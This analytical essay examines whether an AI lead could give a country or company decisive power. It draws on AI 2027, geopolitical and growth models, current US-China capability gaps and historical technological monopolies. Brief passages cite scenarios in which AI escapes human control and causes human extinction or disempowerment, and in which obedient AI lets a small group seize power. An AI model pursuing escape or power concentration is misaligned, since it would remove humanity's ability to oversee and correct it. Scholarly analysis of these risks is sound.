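The worst miss in the table is the political forecast that China's leaders would pool chips at a hardened site. In the scenario, the pooled chips and hardened site allow DeepCent to withstand American sabotage and stay within two months of OpenBrain. Without them, the United States might pull further ahead, or there might be less of a race. AI 2027 could extend trend lines for computing power and coding ability, but it had none for a decision by China's leaders.

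The writers moved their forecasts later during 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months after the equivalent step in the story. That pace may already be too slow, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that AI had been advancing at a drastic pace since about the summer.

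Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also now allow for the time it takes to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely. This revision matters more for a decisive lead, because a two-month lead would be a smaller advantage in a slower explosion.

The good early record is only weak evidence for the later chapters. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the full chain has an 11% chance. If four of them come true and the other six still have an 80% chance each, that rises to 26%. But the writers consider everything after 2026 much less certain, because AI would be changing the trends they had extrapolated. They also graded their own predictions. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an independent project that follows the same predictions, with evidence for and against each one.

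None of the writers wanted either ending, and in July 2026 they published a scenario they would prefer, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent making it safe and spreading its power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that under this plan, companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and be open about "everything but the model weights". Sharing methods this widely would make a secret lead much harder to build.

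### A shorter chain with three endings

*AI 2027* follows particular people through particular months. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, leave out the characters and the dates and keep only the steps that they think the outcome depends on:

1. No international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, so the superpowers race.
2. AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research.
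3. The best AI now makes the fastest improvements to AI, so the leader's advantage grows.
4. The advantage becomes large enough to overwhelm everyone else.

Amadori and colleagues see three ways for an AI race between superpowers to end. If the leader completes the race and keeps control of its AI, it dominates the world and no other state can challenge it. If rivals can see or predict that they are about to lose, they attack the leader's AI programme, which starts a highly destructive war between major powers. If the AI escapes human control, humanity dies out or permanently loses power. In this model, middle powers can do little except ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

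A short chain of events loses less probability than a long one because fewer steps have to come true. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 41% chance. But keeping the chain short also makes it vague, and few of the steps have a date or a measurement that would let anyone grade them as people have graded *AI 2027*.

Amadori and colleagues separately consider a plateau, in which progress stops before AI can automate AI research. They expect many factors to shape events in this case, which makes it harder to predict, and they model it in less detail. Some countries could still lose much of their independence. They warn in their summary that middle powers would have less diplomatic leverage if companies based in a superpower automated large parts of their economies. Democracies would face further dangers, because they are especially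 vulnerable to mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of power conflict with their values.

### Does access to AI decide everything?

Amadori and colleagues base their model on the claim that futures with fast AI progress are easier to predict than most, because one factor, access to AI, overwhelmingly determines what happens. They add that once AI has automated AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, but this depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement.

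Suppose a system's capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*ᵖ, and the leader starts 20% ahead of the follower with the same resources. The table gives their positions when the follower is five times as capable as at the start.

| Value of *p* | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (improvements get harder to find) | 5 | 5.4 | 9% |
| 1 (steady exponential growth) | 5 | 6 | 20% |
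| 2 (each improvement makes the next much easier) | 5 | 30 | 500% |

The leader's proportional advantage shrinks when *p* is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. The bottom row matches Bostrom's faster case once the AI does all the work. A leader with more chips could pull away even with a lower *p*. For example, if *p* is 1 but the leader grows twice as fast as the follower, the leader also reaches 30 when the follower reaches 5. The claim that a lead can only grow is therefore plausible for a state with far more computing power, but it does not always hold, and it assumes that the follower cannot copy or steal the leader's work.

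The leader also has to turn AI into power before the follower catches up. In *AI 2027*, superhuman systems quickly design new robots in early 2028 but then have to wait for equipment and factories. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and needs eighteen months to build a decisive arsenal. The follower will have equally good AI for the last twelve of those months and can build defences. The follower will be too late only if the leader's factories also improve themselves, or if the leader can use its AI to do crippling damage without building much, for example through cyberattacks.

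Even if the premise is correct, access to AI might determine only which state would win a completed race. Whether any state wins would still depend on whether rivals can see what the leader is doing, whether they dare to attack, and whether anyone can control the finished system, which are the points on which the three endings differ. Similarly, OpenBrain is ahead at the branch point in both versions of *AI 2027*, and a committee vote and successful safety research make the difference between an American world government and human extinction.

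### The dispute over who should be ahead

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the "free world" had to win the AI race, and that a comfortable lead would also give it room to slow down and make superintelligence safe. His predictions also form a chain of events, and most of the important ones have not happened yet. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists superintelligence and a decisive advantage as pending, since he expected them in the 2030s.

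Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, considers it reckless to build AI too fast and wants developers to slow the growth of its capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But he also thinks that if others refuse to build AI, they may leave it to authoritarian powers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay he published in January, in which he writes, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." In that essay he names China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and calls its government an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state.

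The best argument for this position starts with a dictator's usual dependence on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or join a revolt. *AI 2027* points out that loyal AI systems could replace all of them. If a dictatorship also used such systems to dominate other countries, neither its own people nor a foreign power might ever be able to remove it. Courts, voters or the press might at least be able to correct a democratic leader's mistake. Because the harm would be so lasting, one could accept this argument while thinking an authoritarian takeover fairly unlikely.

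Anthropic makes a related case in two scenarios for 2028. It argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that they already have a substantial advantage in computing power, which they mainly need to avoid wasting. Anthropic develops frontier AI and has a commercial interest in policies that keep American companies ahead. But its argument fits the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the United States can give up its lead for safety only because its chips let it recover.

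Critics question whether a better model would lead to world domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls Amodei's case "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. He argues that a lead in models need not bring domination if AI is not powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, and he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that was.

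A second objection is that seeking a lead could cause the danger it is meant to avert. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the EA Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma. Chinese leaders who read that democracies must gain an overwhelming advantage have a reason to race harder. Rendall and colleagues add that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power as a cause of war. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) criticizes Amodei from the other side, objecting to any slowdown.

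Bauschard and Amodei agree on more than this exchange suggests. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and he wants democracies to be strong enough to deter aggression. The danger of an authoritarian lead is a good reason to prevent one, but rough equality would also prevent it, and would alarm China less than a democratic lead would. Those who want a clear democratic lead must therefore also argue that equality would not last because a small gap could quickly become a decisive one. That is likely if *p* is well above 1 and rivals cannot copy each other's work. If improvements get harder to find, or methods leak within months, democracies could settle for staying close to the frontier, and they would lose much less from a verified slowdown.

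## How long technological leads last: today's AI gap and earlier cases

The leader is six months ahead in Bostrom's worked example and two months ahead at the turning point of *AI 2027*. The real gap between the United States and China is about as long, and so far it has not let either country dominate the other.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of model capability. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute has since estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Ahmed (2026), in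 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could widen to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

Others think the gap has gone. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reports, because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which trailed only the two newest American models in one independent ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

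A small gap in scores can take months to close. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. A four-month lag implies that the frontier has recently been rising at about 24 points a year. If progress keeps accelerating, a follower could stay four months behind while the capability gap grows.

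The apparent size of a lead also depends on the test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to judge all models by one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era. Once most models can pass a test, it no longer separates them. Kimi K3 looked nearly level in the general ranking, but British and American government testers found it far behind at hacking. It scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of the benchmarks gives a model a software vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A country might therefore be only weeks behind on average but much further behind in an ability that its rival could use against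 it.

### How China keeps up

According to Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, measured by chip cluster performance, and China had 15%. This five-to-one advantage has produced a lead of only about half a year, partly because Chinese developers can draw on American work.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The other part comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, help from American models and distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. They pay particular attention to distillation because it plausibly makes a large difference and American companies could do something about it. Reuters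 reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports.

The distribution of talent also makes a close race more likely. Segal writes that the United States attracts the most talented researchers, while China trains nearly half of top-tier researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Researchers can carry methods from one employer to another, and export controls on chips don't prevent this.

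A follower can distil only a model it can query. If an American company kept its best system for its own research, Chinese developers could distil only the weaker models on sale, though spies might still steal the best one. Public benchmarks would also understate the lead, since outsiders could not test the best system.

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that today's gap matters less than what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. China's homegrown progress would continue, but there would be fewer new American models to copy. The more China relies on American models, the more slowly it would catch up during a pause.

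Anthropic proposes locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, much longer than the present one, and thinks such a lead would be enormously advantageous by 2028 (quoted in Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). It estimates that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The present ratio is five to one, which suggests that an advantage in chips might not deliver such a lead unless the restrictions also stopped most of the copying.

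### From better models to national power

Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test, but national power also depends on how widely people use AI and on the factors that Bauschard lists, such as manufacturing, energy and minerals. The United States and China are ahead in different areas. American private investment in AI was nearly twelve times China's in 2024, but the Chinese government spent an estimated $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States and dominates the supply of critical minerals used in advanced American chips. In the second half of 2025, the United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, neither of which leads in frontier models.

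In the American war with Iran in 2026, for example, AI helped speed up targeting, but the United States then ran into limits at other stages of the war. The Pentagon used AI to help find targets and struck more than 2,000 in four days. Ferguson thinks press reports exaggerated how much AI contributed, but he notes that hitting so many targets so fast ran down stocks of some munitions that will take many months to replace. AI also did not give the United States a good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, a few drones and some mines.

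### Two cases of exclusive access

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave access, along with $100 million in usage credits, to more than 50 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix their software first. According to Ferguson, the flaws Mythos found included one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. In June, Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear.

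Anthropic expected open-source developers, foreign programmes and others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Within the United States, Mythos was unmatched for a shorter time. Ferguson thought in early June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already be as good, and on 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards against misuse. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the head of the Chinese company that makes the GLM models promised a model of that class before the first quarter of 2027. If the company succeeds, the American lead in this ability will have lasted about nine months.

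A company, rather than the US government, decided who could use Mythos, and it used the lead mainly for defence. That choice made the lead less useful for attack, because repairing flaws in widely used software protects Chinese users along with everyone else. A government planning an attack would have kept those flaws secret.

Secrecy played a larger part in the second case. On 5 December 2026, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers.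 The *Financial Times* reported that the discoveries do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

For a time, the United States has had knowledge that its rivals may lack, and its allies have relied on Washington to brief them. Britain's cybersecurity agency received a briefing and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But two companies found weaknesses independently, so a developer a few months behind might well find them too. Every government also now knows from the announcement that there is something to look for, and has a reason to change its cryptography. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the newer standards faster, and the two companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. Once a rival has made the same change, the secret will be little help in reading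 its new messages, though the United States could still read any vulnerable ones it recorded earlier.

In both cases the advantage was narrow, and its holders gave up much of it by warning people. Neither case establishes how long a government could keep its lead in a broader capability that it never announced.

### Britain in the industrial revolution

Britain's industrial lead lasted for most of a century. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's percentage of world manufacturing output in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982):

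| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 33.3 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 29.8 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 19.7 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 6.2 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

Output per person shows the technological lead better than these totals, because China's large share came from a very large number of people working by hand. In 1860, Britain manufactured about three times as much per person as the United States. The United States had passed Britain in total output by 1900, and Germany had by 1913.

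Britain tried to keep its industrial methods from spreading by banning skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. The methods spread anyway. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left for America in 1789, and had spinning machinery running in Rhode Island within two years. After the bans ended, British firms sold machines to the countries that later overtook Britain.

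Britain used force against states that had not adopted its industrial technology, but it never used its lead to stop the United States or Germany from industrialising, and countries able to copy its machines caught up. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, Britain defeated China with steamships and guns, although China had a much bigger economy and still had the larger total manufacturing output. In the case of AI, this precedent should worry middle powers and poorer countries more than it worries China.

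### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. The arsenal was small for most of that time. According to declassified US government figures, it had 2 weapons at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. For the first two or three years, therefore, the United States probably had too few bombs to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and it had many more only when the monopoly was almost over.

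Soviet scientists and industry ended the American nuclear monopoly, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence. Theft therefore saved perhaps two or three years. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. A government with a lead in AI could also misjudge how long its lead will last, and might delay too long if it overestimates the time left or act rashly if it underestimates it.

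The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme, despite calls for a first strike. The American nuclear monopoly did not make Stalin obedient. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and the Americans responded with an airlift. Ferguson compares the period after the release of Mythos to those years, although he admits the analogy is imperfect. A company can sell access to a model, or lose a copy of it, far more easily than a government can lose a bomb.

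### American primacy after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, the United States had no equal. Its economy was about 16 times the size of China's at market exchange rates, according to World Bank data. That ratio fell to about 1.3 by 2021, then rose to about 1.6 in 2024. Adjusted for China's lower prices, the Chinese economy overtook the American one in the 2010s. The military gap narrowed less. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion and China's at an estimated $314 billion.

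Scholars disagree about whether this period has ended. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that the United States still has no equal in power, though its lead has shrunk. Those who think the period has ended, or is ending, mostly cite China's growth, which relied on foreign technology, investment and access to American customers.

The United States considered preventing this kind of challenge. A Pentagon planning draft that leaked in 1992 listed stopping any new rival from emerging as a main objective, but officials toned it down after an outcry. The United States later supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, expecting trade to benefit both countries. It used its military superiority against much weaker states, including Iraq, Serbia and Afghanistan. It imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China only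 in October 2022, after three decades of Chinese growth.

These three leads lasted from four years to most of a century, and no leader used force to stop its main rival. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the leaders had different reasons for restraint. Britain and the United States profited from trade with the countries that were catching up, and an attack on the Soviet Union would have meant another world war. Both reasons would be weaker for a government that expected AI to make its lead permanent and let it win a war with few losses.

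### Adoption and the cost of staying ahead

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that rose furthest were those that most widely spread a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, through their economies. Spreading such a technology takes decades and depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on schools and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. Ding therefore questions whether being first matters as much as it does in the usual explanation of economic power, in which a country gets ahead by dominating invention in the newest industries.

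Ding tests the two explanations on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain gained an early advantage because its many skilled mechanics put machinery to wide use. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. It never did, Ding argues, because the United States was better at putting computers to use throughout its economy.

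If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in models will do little to change the balance of power, because adoption will take far longer than imitation. The low American rank in AI use would then be more worrying than Kimi K3's score. But that rank is based on whether people use AI at all, while Ding's theory concerns how deeply companies build a technology into their work. The theory also explains long-run economic growth, so it does not rule out a sudden military advantage from a capability that needs little adoption, such as a cyberweapon. Economists raise slow diffusion as an objection to models in which one country outgrows the rest.

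Adoption may be slow, but staying at the frontier is expensive in the meantime. In October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the United States and China as "AI empires". They argue that both countries can make others dependent by controlling models, chips, infrastructure and capital, even without building alliances or using force. But empires usually fail because defending their possessions exhausts them, according to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026). Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think the outcome of the AI contest may therefore depend on who can pay for it rather than on who reaches AGI first.

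Their example of a lead that undermined itself is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. It was so much better than earlier battleships that it made Britain's existing fleet obsolete, and Germany could compete in the new class from almost the same starting point. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, and began paying old-age pensions in the same period. An AI breakthrough could have a similar effect if it made the leader's stock of chips or data less useful.

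The essay generalises this into a trilemma, according to *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation and summary. It argues that a great power can hardly maintain technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare at home all at once, though it can manage two of the three. In 2024, the US government spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. China also has a debt burden and still lacks the most advanced chips.

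The economist Andrew Watt objects that debt in a country's own currency does not crush a government that issues that currency. He would separate financial claims from real resources, since a country cannot use the same workers and materials for two things at once. British history partly supports him. After 1945, Britain had to borrow dollars, which it could not print, from the United States, whereas American debt is in dollars. The argument that cost could end a lead is stronger when it concerns electricity, chips and skilled workers, which no central bank can create. Even then, exhaustion could end a lead that needs decades of spending, but it would come too late to stop a leader who needed only a year.

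### What earlier technologies could not do

Older technologies did help improve themselves to a limited extent. Engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools, and steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. But people still had to think of each improvement, and those people could emigrate, train others or sell what they knew. Slater could take the cotton mill to Rhode Island because the knowledge was in his head. The large supply of engineers that Ding describes mattered for the same reason, since factories could do little with a new machine without people who knew how to adapt it.

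The atomic bomb was the most powerful of these technologies, but having one did not help physicists design the next. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable two-stage design in November 1955, each after years of human work. An AI that could do research would have shortened that work for the United States but not for the Soviet Union, unless the Soviet Union had an equally good one.

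## Economic models of one country outgrowing the rest

A country with AGI and capable robots could expand its workforce without waiting for its population to grow or for schools to train engineers. It could spend its output on more artificial workers, whose output would pay for still more. If this loop ran faster there than elsewhere, the country might end up producing nearly everything in the world. It could then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone or broken any international rule.

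### Growth that keeps accelerating

Tom Davidson sets out this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. Countries have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. American output is about eight times British output, and it still would be after a century if both economies grew exponentially at the same rate.

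After AGI, growth could become superexponential, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising, as it does for AI capability in Bostrom's faster case. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so a country twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

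| Year | Larger country's output (growth rate) | Smaller country's output (growth rate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 (7%) | 1.25 (2.5%) | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 (20%) | 1.7 (3.3%) | 6 |
| 24 | 50 (100%) | 1.9 (3.8%) | 26 |

Most of the divergence comes just before year 25, when the equation gives the larger country infinite output. The equation must stop being accurate before then, so the argument works only if growth becomes very fast before physical limits slow it down. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years. He thinks it could double in weeks with the best possible technology.

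The equation favours the bigger economy, which after adjustment for prices is China's, even if another country has the better AI.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson then considers four objections. The first is that countries trade, so growth feeds back through a whole trading bloc, not just a single country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other countries traded with one another, they would start three times as large as the United States and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output.

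Davidson thinks the United States could pass 50% of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a 25% share cannot itself grow eightfold. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73%. China could also pass 50% if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required an enormous industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

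The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Semiconductors, for example, depend on specialised steps in many countries. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML makes its chip-printing machines. Davidson replies that other countries would suffer too. If every country's output fell to a third, a United States that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than half. It could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get a favourable trade deal. With output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover from any loss.

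This reply depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output when trade stops. If American output then falls by two-thirds and everyone else's falls by half, the two sides end up equal, each with 20% of the old world total. Countries that make the parts that are hardest to replace would therefore have more bargaining power than their size suggests.

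### Can the leader stop others copying?

Davidson finds the objection about diffusion fairly convincing. He expects a lot of copying because American AI companies would profit from selling abroad. AI that does mental work is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. The companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for instance, and German workers would follow the AI's instructions to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany.

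To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales, which would reduce American output and might send customers to Chinese suppliers. Davidson also doubts that Americans would want to make the world poorer to dominate other democracies. He writes that it could still happen if a small group seized power in the United States and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy. It could also happen if the United States and its allies acted together against authoritarian states, extending their existing export controls on chips.

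Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks this overestimates how readily technology would spread to rivals, because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, a rival that took six months to copy a product would end up 50 years behind, measured at today's rate of progress. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because AI systems would hold the knowledge that human researchers hold now, and a government could control those systems more easily than a whole industry of people.

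Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, and that a copier has the advantage of starting with the finished product. However, Kokotajlo was assuming a follower without superintelligence, or one whose AI was six months behind in the middle of an intelligence explosion, while Davidson had in mind a follower with comparable AI, perhaps bought from the leader. Davidson accepts that a follower with much worse AI might copy too slowly to matter.

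They still disagree about how fast factories and robots can multiply. Davidson agrees that the leader would win if it could acquire more than half of the world's useful physical capital before the follower's AI caught up. If the leader started with 25% and the rest of the world's capital didn't grow, it would have to triple its own. To do that within a six-month lead, it would have to double its capital every 3.8 months. If doubling took a year, tripling would take 19 months.

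Davidson has estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, though he now thinks it could be much shorter if a burst of software progress came first. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a more extreme case, in which superintelligent systems develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months, between 5% and 50%. He also thinks a small country could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or possibly months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

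Existing companies could also slow the leader down. ASML might refuse a poor offer and wait six months to deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work for long, since a superintelligent customer could steal ASML's data, hire away its staff or outbid it for parts. If he is right, the leader would be using force or fraud after all, and its route to dominance would no longer be distinctive for being peaceful.

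### Precedent, space and a single company

The last of the four objections is that members of the winning bloc might not trust each other. If 100 people had equal shares of the world economy and 51 of them formed a bloc that outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

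A second way for a country to get ahead is to take resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than all other countries. But a country with 60% of world output might not be able to take more than 60% of the resources available in space, because its rivals would see the danger and compete.

Taking resources in space could make a country's temporary lead permanent, even if its share of them only matched its share of world output. Without new resources, a leader with 90% of world output would eventually run out of technologies to discover, and other countries would catch up. If it took 90% of the solar system's resources before that happened, the others could match its technology and still have only a ninth of its resources.

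Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion, and he does not know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks a bloc of allies is the most likely to try. He also considers a single company with a monopoly on frontier AI. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

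### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

In Davidson's equation, the larger economy's lead always grows unless something outside the equation stops it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) builds diffusion into the equations, so a lead can shrink or grow. The model has a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc, and AGI that can fully replace human labour. It tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI (*x*), how much of it their economies use (*z*), and their hardware, such as chips, data centres and power (*h*). The gaps are measured in natural logarithms, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

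| Gap | Change per year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | *φ* + *ax* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*) | A temporary head start, the effect of the gap on itself, and what the leader learns by using more AI |
| Deployment | *ξ* + *ρx* + *bz* − *τ* × (any excess of *z* over *h*) | A temporary head start, wider use of better AI, the effect of the gap on itself, and a penalty when hardware runs short |
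| Hardware | *ψ* + *μy* + *ch* | A temporary head start, reinvestment of extra income, and the effect of the gap on itself |

The income gap *y* combines the gaps in technology, deployment and ordinary capital. Sytsma writes *a*, *b* and *c* as versions of the Greek letter lambda. Of the three, *a* matters most. When *a* is negative, copying and catching up shrink the technology gap. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. When *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader build even better AI, as in an intelligence explosion.

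A lead can also grow when *a* is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when *βρ* is greater than *ab*. *βρ* measures the strength of a loop in which using AI improves it and better AI gets more use, while *ab* measures the strength of the forces that close the gaps. If *a* and *b* are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, because their product is only 0.01. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though rivals are still copying.

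Two further conditions give Sytsma four cases: whether hardware limits the use of AI, and whether investment responds quickly to higher productivity.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment adjusts quickly** | Learning through use can widen the lead, and income follows at once | The leader can widen its lead by spending its extra income on hardware |
| **Investment adjusts slowly** | The same loop operates, but incomes diverge later | The spending loop operates with delays, as past income gaps become future capacity |

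Scarce hardware holds back the leader at first, but it can later protect its lead if a richer country can buy new capacity faster than a poorer one. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but does not prevent it.

### Results of the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. For each combination of head start and investment speed, the lead would eventually disappear in about 20% of the runs, while between 39% and 62% reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. If the two sides began as equals, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for all 20 years to produce such a gap.

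The lowest figure came from a three-month head start with slow investment, and the highest from a 24-month head start with fast investment. A longer head start mainly made the divergent runs more extreme and had little effect on how many runs converged.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive *a*, so AI progress reinforced itself. In almost all the others, the leader widened the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two runs reached it solely through the loop between use and learning, because a shortage of hardware usually limited the growth in AI use.

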